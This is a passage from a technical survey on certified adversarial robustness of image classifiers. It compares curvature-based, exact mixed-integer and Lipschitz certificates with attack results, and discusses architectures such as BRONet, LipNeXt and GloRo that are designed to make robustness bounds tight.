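*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) derives an equivalent formula. With several rival classes, the certificate is the smallest of their radii. If $K=0$, the formula reduces to $m/g$. For $4-x^2$ at $x=1$, where $K=2$, it gives $6/(2+4)=1$, which is the true radius. The best local Lipschitz certificate was 0.82.

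In the example with $m=2$ and $g=4$, a curvature bound of 10 certifies about 0.35, and a curvature bound of 1,000 certifies only about 0.06. If the margin's Lipschitz constant is $L=20$, the Lipschitz certificate is $2/20=0.10$, which lies between them. Entesari and colleagues give a condition for the second-order radius to be at least as large, which here becomes

$$K\le\frac{2L(L-g)}{m}=320.$$

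The second-order bound is therefore tighter than the Lipschitz bound only when $K$ is known to be small, though $K$ can be somewhat larger where the slope at the input is much smaller than the Lipschitz constant.

Nobody can certify a larger radius from $m$, $g$ and $K$ alone, because the margin along a line could be $2-4t-5t^2$, which has $m=2$, $g=4$ and $K=10$ and reaches zero at about 0.35. But $2-4t+5t^2$ has the same three values and never falls below 1.2. The norm of the Hessian does not show whether a downward slope steepens or levels off, so a separate limit on downward curvature can give a larger radius.

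Overestimating $K$ shrinks the certified radius less than overestimating $L$ by the same factor. The radius is inversely proportional to $L$, but $K$ appears under a square root, so a value of $K$ that is 100 times too large shrinks the radius by a factor of at most 10.

### Why the curvature at the input is not enough

A computer can calculate the Hessian at the input, and it is tempting to use its norm as $K$. Taylor's theorem does not allow this. For a perturbation $\delta$, the margin $f$ satisfies

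$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}\nabla^2 f(\xi)\,\delta,$$

where $\xi$ is some unknown point on the segment between $x$ and $x+\delta$. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, start from this form of the theorem and therefore bound the Hessian over the whole region of allowed inputs.

For the margin $2-4t-100t^4$, using only the curvature at $t=0$ gives too large a radius. That curvature is zero, so the formula gives 0.5, but the margin reaches zero at about 0.30. Within a distance $R$, the curvature can reach $1{,}200R^2$. Using that as $K$ and capping the result at $R$, as in the local Lipschitz formula, certifies a radius of about 0.21 for the best choice of $R$.

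ReLU networks are the extreme case, because their Hessian is zero almost everywhere but their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. For example, the margin $2-4t-16\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t-0.1)$ has a slope of size 4 at $t=0$ and a Hessian of zero everywhere except $t=0.1$, so setting $K=0$ in the formula gives a radius of 0.5. That radius is too large, because the slope has size 20 beyond $t=0.1$ and the margin reaches zero at $t=0.18$. The Lipschitz certificate, $2/20=0.10$, remains valid.

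Second-order certificates therefore need smooth units, such as the sigmoid, tanh or softplus. Softplus is a rounded ReLU, $\log(1+e^{\beta t})/\beta$, where a larger $\beta$ makes the bend sharper. Its second derivative peaks at $\beta/4$, so replacing the ReLU in the example with softplus gives $K=4\beta$. Once $\beta$ exceeds about 80, the bend is so sharp that $K$ exceeds 320 and the Lipschitz certificate is better again.

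The proof by Entesari and colleagues needs only a limit on how much the gradient can change per unit of distance, not a second derivative. It therefore covers the usual ELU, which is linear above zero and exponential below. The ELU's slope changes continuously, but its second derivative does not exist at zero. They also compare the gradient only with its value at the input, instead of comparing every pair of points. For tanh itself, this kind of "anchored" constant at $x=2$ is below 0.582, while the global Lipschitz constant is 1.

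### Singla and Feizi's certificate

The formula is useful only with a proved value of $K$. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived what they believed to be the first such bound for deep networks. A network with one input and one hidden unit, $v\,\sigma(wx+b)$, has second derivative $v\,w^2\,\sigma''(wx+b)$. Their bound for deeper networks has the same structure:

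$$K=h\sum_i a_i^2\,s_i.$$

The sum runs over the hidden layers. $h$ is the largest absolute second derivative of the activation, about 0.096 for the sigmoid and 0.77 for tanh. $a_i$ is a Lipschitz bound for the part of the network leading to layer $i$, and $s_i$ bounds the effect that any single unit in that layer can have on the margin. Singla and Feizi compute $a_i$ by multiplying spectral norms, so the overestimate caused by misalignment between layers is squared in $K$. A product 100 times too large makes its term 10,000 times too large, but because the radius formula takes a square root, the certified radius shrinks by a factor of at most 100.

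The paper uses a tighter method for networks with one hidden layer. The Hessian of such a network is a weighted sum of fixed matrices, one per hidden unit, and only the weights depend on the input. Setting each weight to its highest or lowest possible value gives separate bounds on upward and downward curvature. These bounds can still be loose, because there may be no input at which all the weights reach those values at once.

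Singla and Feizi did not use the closed formula. They chose a number $\eta\ge0$ and looked for the point $z$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\|z-x\|^2+\eta f(z).$$

At the nearest boundary point, $f$ is zero, so the expression equals half the squared true radius. The minimum over all points cannot be higher, so every $\eta$ gives a lower bound on the true radius. Finding this minimum is hard in general because $f$ may have many local minima. But the squared-distance term has curvature 1 in every direction, and if $\eta K\le1$, any negative curvature in $\eta f$ cannot outweigh it. The expression is then convex, and gradient descent can find its minimum. The program searches for the best $\eta$ within that limit.

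If the margin is zero at the point it finds, the point lies on the boundary and its distance equals the lower bound. No boundary point can be nearer, so the certificate is exact and the point is the best possible attack. If the margin is still positive because $\eta$ has reached $1/K$, the certificate may be loose.

The linear margin $2-4t$ has a true radius of 0.5. Suppose a pessimistic analysis gives $K=10$. The closed formula then certifies a radius of 0.35. The optimisation stops at a distance of 0.4, where the margin is still 0.4, and gives a lower bound of 0.49 on the true radius. This bound is tighter because the optimisation evaluates the margin away from the input, where the formula assumes the worst case. Singla and Feizi certify the distance to the point found, here 0.4, which is valid but smaller than the lower bound unless the point lies on the boundary. When $K$ is 8 or below,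 the point lies on the boundary and both values equal 0.5.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the share of test images that met the exactness condition depended heavily on training. For ordinary sigmoid networks with two, three and four layers, the share was 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01%. When Singla and Feizi added a penalty on $K$ to the training objective, the shares rose to 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53%. Test accuracy fell from 98.77% to 98.30% with two layers and from 98.22% to 95.24% with four.

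These certificates cover only the boundary with the runner-up class, which may not be the nearest one, so an "exact" certificate may not equal the true radius. The certified accuracies below are therefore upper limits on what the method would certify against all nine other digits.

### What the penalty changed

Singla and Feizi compared $K$ with the largest curvature they found at test images, averaging both over pairs of classes. The table gives their results for sigmoid networks trained on attacked MNIST images. Curvature away from the test images may be higher, so the ratios are upper limits on how loose $K$ is.

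| Layers | Penalty on $K$ | Measured curvature | Proved bound $K$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 7.2 | 72 | 10 |
| 3 | none | 19.2 | 3,295 | 171 |
| 4 | none | 87.0 | 343,582 | 3,949 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1.7 | 10.2 | 6.1 |

With four layers, the penalty lowered the measured curvature by a factor of about 52 and the bound $K$ by a factor of about 34,000, so most of the improvement in $K$ came from making the network easier to analyse. Certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 rose from zero to 93.41%, while accuracy under attack rose from 83.04% to 94.65%. The unpenalised network already withstood attacks on most images, but its bound was too loose to certify any of them at that radius.

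How the curvature method compares with CROWN also depends heavily on $K$. CROWN certifies a network by bounding each unit's output between two straight lines. On ordinary four-layer sigmoid networks, CROWN's average certified radius was 0.195 and the curvature method's was 0.0045. On networks trained with the penalty, CROWN averaged 0.41 and the curvature method 1.05.

Singla and Feizi got their main result by combining the penalty with training on attacked images. At an L2 radius of 1.58, their two-layer softplus network had a certified accuracy of 69.79% on MNIST. The best result from interval methods, which pass ranges of possible values through the network, was 44.96% for a two-layer ReLU network. Part of the difference came from ordinary accuracy, which was 98.68% for their network and 89.49% for the other. At a radius of 0.5, the lead shrank to about 4 points (95.5% against 91.38%).

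On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised a two-layer network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 14.10% to 26.50%, but such networks misclassify more than half of the images even without an attack.

### Better curvature bounds since 2020

Singla and Feizi's bound applies to a single score of a plain network. Entesari and colleagues replaced it with a rule for any two functions applied in turn. If the inner function has Lipschitz constant $L_1$ and curvature bound $K_1$, and the outer function has $L_2$ and $K_2$, the combination has curvature at most

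$$L_2K_1+K_2L_1^2.$$

Applied repeatedly, the rule covers convolutional networks and networks with shortcut connections between layers. It also allows the use of better Lipschitz bounds than the product of spectral norms. On a six-layer MNIST network, the new value of $K$ gave larger radii than Singla and Feizi's under the same optimisation.

Under this rule, the curvature bound grows quickly with depth when the layers' Lipschitz constants exceed 1. Four layers, each with Lipschitz constant 2 and curvature 1, have a combined bound of 120. If each layer has Lipschitz constant 1 instead, the bound is the sum of the layers' curvatures, which is 4. Entesari and colleagues use such layers in some of their networks. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) relies on the same simplification to bound Hessians in control problems.

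Entesari and colleagues penalised curvature when training a six-layer fully connected network, which reached 52.09% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. The same architecture trained with a Lipschitz-based method reached 42.73%, so the gain is large for networks of this kind. On all test inputs, the penalised network's second-order radius was at least as large as its Lipschitz radius. Lai and colleagues' Lipschitz-based network, which has a very different architecture, reached 70.6% at 36/255, so these results don't show that using curvature is the best route to certified accuracy.

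A curvature bound can also prove that an attack exists, because it limits how quickly the slope can level off. If $g^2\ge2Km$, some perturbation of length

$$\frac{g-\sqrt{g^2-2Km}}{K}$$

brings the margin to zero. With $m=2$, $g=4$ and $K=3$, the true radius must lie between 0.43 and 0.67. With $K=10$ the condition fails and the method gives no upper limit. For one CIFAR-10 network, Entesari and colleagues used such proofs to place the accuracy under the worst attack of size 36/255 between 47.16% and 49.74%. An ordinary attack program had already lowered the upper limit to 48.46%, so the proofs did not narrow the range in that case.

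Singla and Feizi tried computing $K$ only near the input. That helped two-layer networks, raising the average certified radius of an ordinary one from 0.50 to 0.58, but made little difference for deeper ones. Sharifi and Fazlyab developed a local method for deep networks that considers only the slopes and curvatures each unit can have within the region. They combine it with branch and bound, a search that splits a region into smaller pieces and computes a bound for each. Splitting suits second-order bounds because halving the size of a piece divides the curvature term by four. With $g=4$, $L=20$ and $K=1{,}000$, the second-order bound is worse at a distance of 0.1 but better at every distance below 0.032.

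Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, go one order further. They use the actual Hessian at the input and bound how fast it can change. If $\lambda$ is the strongest downward curvature at the input, and $M$ is a Lipschitz constant for the Hessian, the margin falls by at most

$$gr+\tfrac12\lambda r^2+\tfrac16Mr^3.$$

With $m=2$, $g=4$ and $\lambda=2$, the certified radius is about 0.40 when $M=20$, compared with 0.35 from $K=10$. But when $M=1{,}000$, it is only 0.19. The radius now depends on a bound on the third derivative instead of the second, and the layer-by-layer bound on $M$ contains the cube of the earlier layers' Lipschitz constant, where the bound on $K$ contains the square. Entesari and Fazlyab compute the Lipschitz, curvature and third-order bounds together and keep the best, so the extra term never makes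 the result worse.

Their conversion to L-infinity weakens the bound considerably for images, because changing each of $n$ numbers by up to $\epsilon$ allows a change of L2 length up to $\epsilon\sqrt n$. The term with $K$ then grows by a factor of $n$, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and the term with $M$ grows by a factor of $n^{3/2}$, or about 170,000.

Averaging a model's output over random noise avoids the layer-by-layer calculation. Singla and Feizi proved that if Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ is added to the input of a two-class classifier, the averaged output has curvature at most $1/s^2$, whatever the network's depth. In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) use the slope of such an average for models that predict a number instead of a label, and certify the distance within which the averaged prediction moves by at most a chosen tolerance.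 With noise of standard deviation 1, output variance 1 and a tolerance of 0.5, their formula based on variance alone certifies a distance of 0.47. If the averaged prediction is also known to have a slope of 0.2, the certified distance rises to about 0.69. In practice they estimate the variance and slope from random samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

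## How large is the gap when it is measured?

The best way to measure how loose a certificate is is to compare its radius with the true radius, which exact methods can compute for some networks. Otherwise, we can compare it with an attack radius, which gives an upper limit on the looseness factor, or with a larger certified radius from a better method, which gives a lower limit. Published ratios include all three kinds, so a gap of 6 in one paper and a gap of 3 in another may not be comparable.

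### Networks whose true radius is known

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed exact distances for classifiers of MNIST digits. They described each ReLU by linear conditions and a switch $a$. If the number $x$ entering the unit lies between a negative limit $l$ and a positive limit $u$, the number $y$ leaving it satisfies

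$$y\ge x,\quad y\ge 0,\quad y\le u\,a,\quad y\le x-l(1-a),\quad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $a=0$ forces $y=0$, and setting $a=1$ forces $y=x$. A solver searches through the settings of all the switches, discarding whole groups of settings at a time, until it has found a perturbation that changes the label and proved that no smaller one does.

The same conditions show where a common family of bounds that are faster to compute loses accuracy. If $a$ may take any value between 0 and 1, no search is needed, and the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly. This is called a linear relaxation, and it allows outputs that the network can't produce. For example, when $l=-1$, $u=1$ and $x=0$, setting $a=0.5$ allows any output from 0 to 0.5, although a ReLU that receives 0 always returns 0. The proof has to cover all these impossible outputs, in every unit at once.

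Tjeng and colleagues measured the gap on small networks not trained to suit these bounds. For 100 MNIST images, they compared the exact L-infinity distance to misclassification as a chosen wrong digit with the lower bounds from several fast methods, most of them linear relaxations. The best method's average bound was less than half the average true distance. The gap was wider for deeper networks.

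They also computed exact results for the whole MNIST test set. The table shows the share of images that a network gets wrong, either unaltered or after some perturbation of the stated L-infinity size. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that raises the network's loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. The last column shows how much of the gap between attack and certificate comes from adversarial examples the attack missed.

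| Network | Size | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Error allowed by earlier certificates | Part of gap due to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, trained on attacked images | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% | 11% |
| Convolutional, trained to be certifiable | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% | 16% |
| Same design, trained for size 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% | 14% |
| Same design, trained for size 0.3 | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% | 25% |
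| Same design, trained for size 0.4 | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% | 42% |

At the smaller perturbation sizes, loose proofs caused nearly all of the gap. At 0.4, the gap between the attack and the earlier certificate was 23 points. The loose proof accounted for 13.5 of these, and the rest came from the almost 10% of test images for which PGD missed adversarial examples. Someone with only those two results might have attributed the whole gap to the proof. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to fail on an image whose true radius was close to the size being tested. Such an image has few adversarial examples within reach, so they are easy to miss.

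Exact distances can also show whether a defence works. Training on attacked images makes current attacks fail more often, but this may only mean that nearby adversarial examples have become harder to find. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used formal verification to find the nearest adversarial examples for small MNIST networks, and found that this kind of training had increased the true distances. The improvement on those networks therefore doesn't depend on the attack used, but the study doesn't guarantee the same for larger networks.

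### Which networks allow an exact answer

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images. It was several orders of magnitude larger than any network that an exact method had handled before. For L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, the solver reached its limit of 20 minutes per image on only 0.31% of the images. The network was a poor classifier, with an error of 73% on unaltered images.

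The number of ReLUs in a network is a weak guide to how long the solver takes. A ReLU needs a switch only if some allowed perturbation turns it on and another turns it off. Two of the MNIST networks had the same design, with 4,804 ReLUs. The one trained to be certifiable needed an average of 121 switches per image, and the solver took 3.5 seconds. The one trained on attacked images needed an average of 546, and the solver took 136 seconds. A third network had only 500 ReLUs, but 298 of them needed switches, and the solver took 312 seconds.

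Computing the smallest perturbation directly is harder than deciding whether one of a given size exists. With no limit on the perturbation, the inputs to each ReLU can vary widely, so more units need switches. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) searched for the smallest L1 perturbation that makes the runner-up class score as high as the top class, which was manageable only for the smaller MNIST networks. In a related test by Tjeng and colleagues, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds when their program ignored the perturbation limit while computing the ranges of the ReLUs. Repeated yes-or-no tests at fixed sizes avoid this problem because each test has a limit.

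The units that slow down an exact solver also loosen a linear relaxation. Tang analysed relaxations that enclose each unit's output between two parallel lines, and bounded their error in terms of the vertical distance between the lines. For a ReLU, the distance is

$$\frac{-l\,u}{u-l}.$$

The error from bounding a unit's output with straight lines is 0.5 for inputs between $-1$ and $1$, and 0.05 for inputs between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. If the unit's input stays on one side of zero, a single line describes the output exactly, so there is no error. Tang concluded that tightness can depend heavily on the configuration of the trained network.

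Older ratios for linear relaxations, such as the 1.5 to 5 reported in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, depend on the networks tested as well as the method. Studies that compute the exact radius probably understate the typical gap, because networks with few ReLUs that can switch between active and inactive are easier both to solve exactly and to bound tightly.

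### A better certificate as the yardstick

Xu and Sivaranjani compared two certificates for one MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 units. The network was trained with a penalty on steep slopes and had a test accuracy of at least 98%. Both certificates divide the margin by $\sqrt2\,L$, where $L$ is a Lipschitz bound. The first uses the product of the layer norms, 236.4, and the second uses local bounds from ECLipsE-Gen-Local. Over 20 sampled points, the average certified L2 radius was 0.0020 with the first and 0.0122 with the second, which is 6.14 times as large.

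The true radius is at least as large as the better certificate, so the average true radius was at least 6.14 times the average radius certified with the product. This ratio does not measure how loose the new certificates are, because both of the certified radii it compares are lower bounds on the true radius.

Local information accounted for the smaller part of the improvement. Xu and Sivaranjani computed $L$ in balls of different sizes around each point. For a ball of radius 0.5, they got 59.96 at all 20 points, so position made no difference. That value is 3.9 times smaller than the product. Using smaller balls contributed the remaining factor of about 1.6. At 8 of the 20 points, the certified radius equalled the radius of the ball, which caps it. Each ball was half the size of the previous one, so trying sizes in between would probably have certified a little more.

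The better certificate was between 4.8 and 32 times as large as the simple one, depending on the point. The highest ratio comes from a point almost on the decision boundary. Its certified radius was so small that the smallest ball, of radius 1/256, was large enough, and in that ball $L$ was only about 7.5. The average improvement could be reported as 7.9, the mean of the 20 individual ratios, or as 6.14, the ratio of the two means.

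Ratios like these do not carry over to other networks. For a randomly generated network with 30 layers, the product bound was about 31 billion, while ECLipsE-Gen-Local gave a bound of 0.009 on the Lipschitz constant within 0.04 of the chosen input. A random network of that depth can be almost flat around an input, which the product of the norms doesn't reflect.

Xu and Sivaranjani also attacked the MNIST network using PGD with an L2 size of 0.5, which raised its test error only to 4.25%. The largest of the 20 certified radii was 0.021. We can't calculate a looseness factor from these numbers because the attack covered the whole test set and the certificates covered only 20 points. Still, a large gap seems to remain even after the improvement.

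### An attack as the yardstick

Zhang and Frank compared certificates with attacks on the same inputs. Their network predicts the rotation angle of a handwritten digit, and they average its predictions over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The certified radius is the L2 distance within which the averaged prediction moves by at most 10 degrees. Because the network predicts an angle instead of a label, this radius is only similar to a classifier's certified radius.

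PGD and bisection were used to search for the smallest perturbation that moves the prediction by more than a set amount on each of 100 test images. On 82 images, the size of the smallest perturbation found was on average 3.41 times the certified radius. The median ratio was 3.48, and most ratios were between 2 and 5.

On the other 18 images, PGD found no such perturbation up to a size of 5, the largest it tried. Zhang and Frank left these images out because their ratios were unknown. But the averages they report for all 100 images and for the 82 they kept imply that the excluded images had a mean certified radius of about 0.20, so their attack radii were on average at least 25 times their certified radii. Including them would raise the mean ratio from 3.4 to at least 7. The median would rise much less, because the excluded images would only add to the top of the ranking.

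The published average therefore covers only the images on which the attack succeeded. The excluded images might be very stable, in which case their certificates are very loose, or PGD might have missed perturbations that would have worked. A failed search makes the attack radius too large because it misses a smaller perturbation that would have worked, although Zhang and Frank write that it could make the radius too small. The measured ratios are therefore upper limits on looseness, apart from sampling error.

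On two of the 82 images, the ratio was below 1 (0.39 and 0.65), which means the attack succeeded inside the certified radius and the certificates appear to be false. Zhang and Frank attribute this to the finite number of noise samples, since each certificate holds only with 95% confidence. Another possible cause is that the attack averages angles around the circle, while the proof applies to an ordinary average. For 175 and $-175$ degrees, the first method gives 180 and the second gives zero.

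A spread from 2 to 5 matters when comparing two models by their certificates, because the model with the smaller certified radius could have the larger true radius.

### Certified and attacked accuracy

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are comparable only if the model, norm and perturbation size are the same. Lai and colleagues (2025) report both under these conditions for their smaller network. From their figures, we can calculate that 92% of the CIFAR-10 images that survived AutoAttack at an L2 perturbation size of 36/255 also had a certificate. At 108/255, the share was 65%.

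That share can be far lower for a network trained without certificates in mind. For Singla and Feizi's four-layer MNIST network, the share at an L2 size of 0.5 was zero without the curvature penalty and nearly 99% with it.

The gap can also shrink without any change to the network. For a CIFAR-10 network at an L-infinity radius of 2/255, PGD gave a lower bound of 48.23% on the adversarial error, and earlier certificates gave an upper bound of 53.59%, a gap of 5.4 points. The exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues tightened these bounds to 49.84% and 50.20%. About two thirds of the reduction came from better proofs and one third from adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

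Some papers compare certified and empirical accuracy under different perturbation norms, so the difference between the two does not measure the gap. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyCAS, a design that combines layers of limited Lipschitz constant with random noise, as narrowing the gap between proved and observed robustness. On HAM10000, a collection of photographs of skin lesions, it reports 60.5% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 65.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in L-infinity, a difference of only 5.3 points.

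The subtraction is meaningless because the two sizes are measured in different norms. Even on a small CIFAR-10 image, an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 length more than three times the certified size. A perturbation can also be large in L1 but small in L-infinity. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* notes that an L1 perturbation of 5, spread evenly over an MNIST image, changes each pixel by only about 0.006.

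The HyCAS figures also come from separately trained models. Dhar and colleagues trained one version on noisy images to compute the certificates and another on attacked images to test against attacks. On unaltered skin photographs, the noise-trained version was 97.2% accurate and the attack-trained version 74.6%. On chest X-rays, the attack-trained version was more accurate under AutoAttack (86.9%) than the noise-trained version was with no attack (81.6%).

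Dhar and colleagues acknowledge the difference in norms when they discuss the trade-off between the two kinds of robustness. Their results may still show that HyCAS does better than other designs on each test separately, but they do not measure how loose its certificates are. Measuring this would require attacking the certified model itself with L2 perturbations of the certified size.

### Estimates that look like certificates

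Some methods avoid loose proofs by estimating the radius. The best known is the CLEVER score, from the 2018 paper *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which also extended the local Lipschitz guarantee to ReLU networks. CLEVER uses the local formula, but estimates the steepest slope in a ball around the input by sampling. The program draws batches of random points from the ball, computes the gradient of the margin at each point, and keeps the largest gradient length in each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima and uses the distribution's upper end as the steepest slope.

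The CLEVER estimate is often much larger than a certified radius, but it is not guaranteed to lie below the true radius, because the sampling may miss the places where the network's scores change fastest. It is therefore not a tighter bound, though it is easy to mistake for one. Ian Goodfellow showed in 2018 that gradient masking, which makes a network's gradients uninformative, can make the estimate too large. This can happen, for example, when the network's scores are flat almost everywhere and change in sudden steps.

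Suppose a classifier takes one number as input and has a margin of 1 at the starting point. The margin stays at 1 up to a distance of 0.2 in both directions, then drops to $-1$ within one millionth of a unit and stays there. The true radius is about 0.2. If CLEVER samples 1,000 points within a distance of 1, the chance that any lands on a drop is about one in a thousand. Otherwise, every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimated slope is also zero. The score is then the largest the method allows, which is the sampling radius of 1, five times the true radius.

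A proved global Lipschitz constant for the same function would be 2 million, which certifies a radius of 0.0000005. That certificate is valid but loose by a factor of 400,000.

Comparing the CLEVER score with an attack may not reveal the problem. PGD also relies on gradients, so it has no direction to follow where the margin is flat and can miss the adversarial examples just beyond 0.2. The score and the attack radius would then both be too large, and might even agree. In this example, an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as trying points at increasing distances, would find the drop immediately. With thousands of pixels, however, trying points in every direction is impractical, and only a proof can rule out an adversarial example that CLEVER and PGD have both missed.

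## Can a network be built so that its bound is tight?

The product of the layers' norms can be a fairly tight bound for one network and a useless one for another. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the steepest slope that a gradient search found within 0.15 of an input. For ResNet-110, an ordinary image classifier, the product was about 23 billion and the steepest slope found was 235, so the product was up to 100 million times too large. For LiResNet, a classifier designed for Lipschitz certificates, the product was 37 and the steepest slope found was 22. Tightness therefore depends on the network as well as the bound, and it can be easier to change the network than to find a better bound.

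Changing the network can also enlarge the true radius, which no proof can do. At the CIFAR-10 picture where ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, its true radius was at most about 0.07, so no proof could certify more than that. At the same picture, Brau and colleagues certified a radius of 0.24 for a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning one whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1. That radius is the network's margin divided by $\sqrt2$, so the margin was only about 0.34, about a thirtieth of ResNet-56's.

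### Layers that preserve length

If no layer stretches distances, the whole network doesn't either, so a designer can make a network 1-Lipschitz one layer at a time. The resulting bound is valid but may be loose. If each of ten layers halves every distance, the true constant is 1/1,024, and a certified radius that assumes a constant of 1 is about a thousand times too small. To keep the bound tight, each layer should preserve distances as far as possible.

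A linear layer preserves every length if its weight matrix $W$ is orthogonal, meaning that $W^{\top}W$ is the identity. The product of any number of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound of 1 is exact. In the earlier example, the bound was 100 times too large because each matrix stretched some directions more than others, and those directions did not line up.

Ordinary training steps destroy orthogonality. An early remedy was to penalise the difference between $W^{\top}W$ and the identity during training, but this leaves the weights only approximately orthogonal. Lai and colleagues instead compute the weights of their network, BRONet, from an unconstrained matrix $V$ with the formula

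$$W=I-2V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}.$$

If $V$ is the column $(1,2)$, $W$ has the rows $(0.6,\,-0.8)$ and $(-0.8,\,-0.6)$, which have length 1 and are perpendicular. Training can change $V$ freely, because $W$ is orthogonal whenever the columns of $V$ are linearly independent.

Hu and colleagues train the orthogonal matrices of their network, LipNeXt, directly. Each training step multiplies the old matrix by a small rotation, so the new matrix is also orthogonal. Computing the rotation exactly requires a matrix exponential, which is slow, but the steps are usually small enough for a short Taylor series to replace it. The errors from this shortcut accumulate, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

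Image classifiers usually also contain convolutions, which compute a new value for each pixel from its neighbourhood. Most convolutions do not preserve length. For example, averaging each pixel with its neighbour turns a row of alternating $1$s and $-1$s into zeros. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel (one number per pixel) preserves all distances only if it shifts the picture, possibly reversing the sign of every value. The proof treats opposite edges as joined. LipNeXt therefore replaces ordinary convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels and orthogonal matrices that mix the channels.

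The activations also affect how tight the bound is. A ReLU never stretches a distance, but it turns all negative numbers into zero, which erases the distances between them. BRONet uses MaxMin, which sorts numbers in pairs, and LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the rest unchanged. The earlier ReLU network for $|x|$ had a product bound of 2, although the true constant is 1. With MaxMin, the first layer can produce $x/\sqrt2$ and $-x/\sqrt2$, which the activation sorts into $|x|/\sqrt2$ and $-|x|/\sqrt2$. A second layer with weights $1/\sqrt2$ and $-1/\sqrt2$ then returns $|x|$. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the product bound equals the true constant of 1.

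Such constraints do not necessarily limit what a network can represent. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks with sorting activations can approximate every Lipschitz function with a single output, but the proof uses the L-infinity norm and may not carry over to L2. Another proof covers 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with shortcut connections. Brau and colleagues know of no general result for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier's list of scores.

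### Training for larger margins

A 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins has tiny certified radii. An ordinary network can lower its training loss by scaling up all its scores, but the Lipschitz constraint limits how far a 1-Lipschitz network can do this. Its training objective therefore has to reward margins large enough to give useful radii.

GloRo, a method that Leino and two co-authors introduced in 2021, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus $\sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the radius to be certified. With $L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, the added amount is 0.354. If "cat" scores 1.2 and "dog" scores 1.0, the extra class has the highest score, 1.354, which counts as an error. An ordinary classification loss then pushes the cat score up relative to the dog score until the margin exceeds 0.354. GloRo does not fix $L$ in advance, so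 training can also reduce the extra class's score by lowering $L$.

A successor called EMMA adjusts the required margin separately for each rival class, so that training concentrates on rivals whose scores are close to the correct class's. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss reduces the weight of pictures whose margins are already large. It multiplies each picture's loss by $(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the correct class after subtracting a fixed offset from that class's score. With $\beta=2$, this factor is 25% for a picture with $p=0.5$ and 0.25% for one with $p=0.95$.

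On CIFAR-100, this loss raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284. A simpler reward for large margins reached 0.275, but with a wider spread of radii. On CIFAR-10, the same loss raised the larger BRONet's certified accuracy from 70.2% to 70.6% at a radius of 36/255, but lowered it from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255.

Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity for large margins, and they prove a lower limit on its average margin loss. That limit is too loose to explain their results. It depends on the average length of the inputs, which is about 30 for CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1. For a 1-Lipschitz network, the limit is negative unless the required margin exceeds about 60, while the margins behind these certified radii are mostly below 1.

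### When the certificate equals the true radius

A two-class classifier can use a single 1-Lipschitz score $F$ that is zero on the decision boundary. Its certified radius at $x$ is $|F(x)|$, which is exact if $F$ is the signed distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues call a network with such a score a signed-distance classifier.

The bound is tight when the gradient of $F$ has length 1. Suppose we start at a point with $F(x)=0.5$ and always move in the direction in which $F$ falls fastest. If the gradient has length 1 all the way, $F$ falls by exactly 1 per unit of distance, so we reach the boundary after travelling 0.5. The true radius is therefore at most 0.5. It is also at least 0.5, because $F$ can't fall faster than 1 per unit of distance in any direction. If the gradient were shorter somewhere on the way, the path would be longer and the certified radius might be smaller than the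 true radius.

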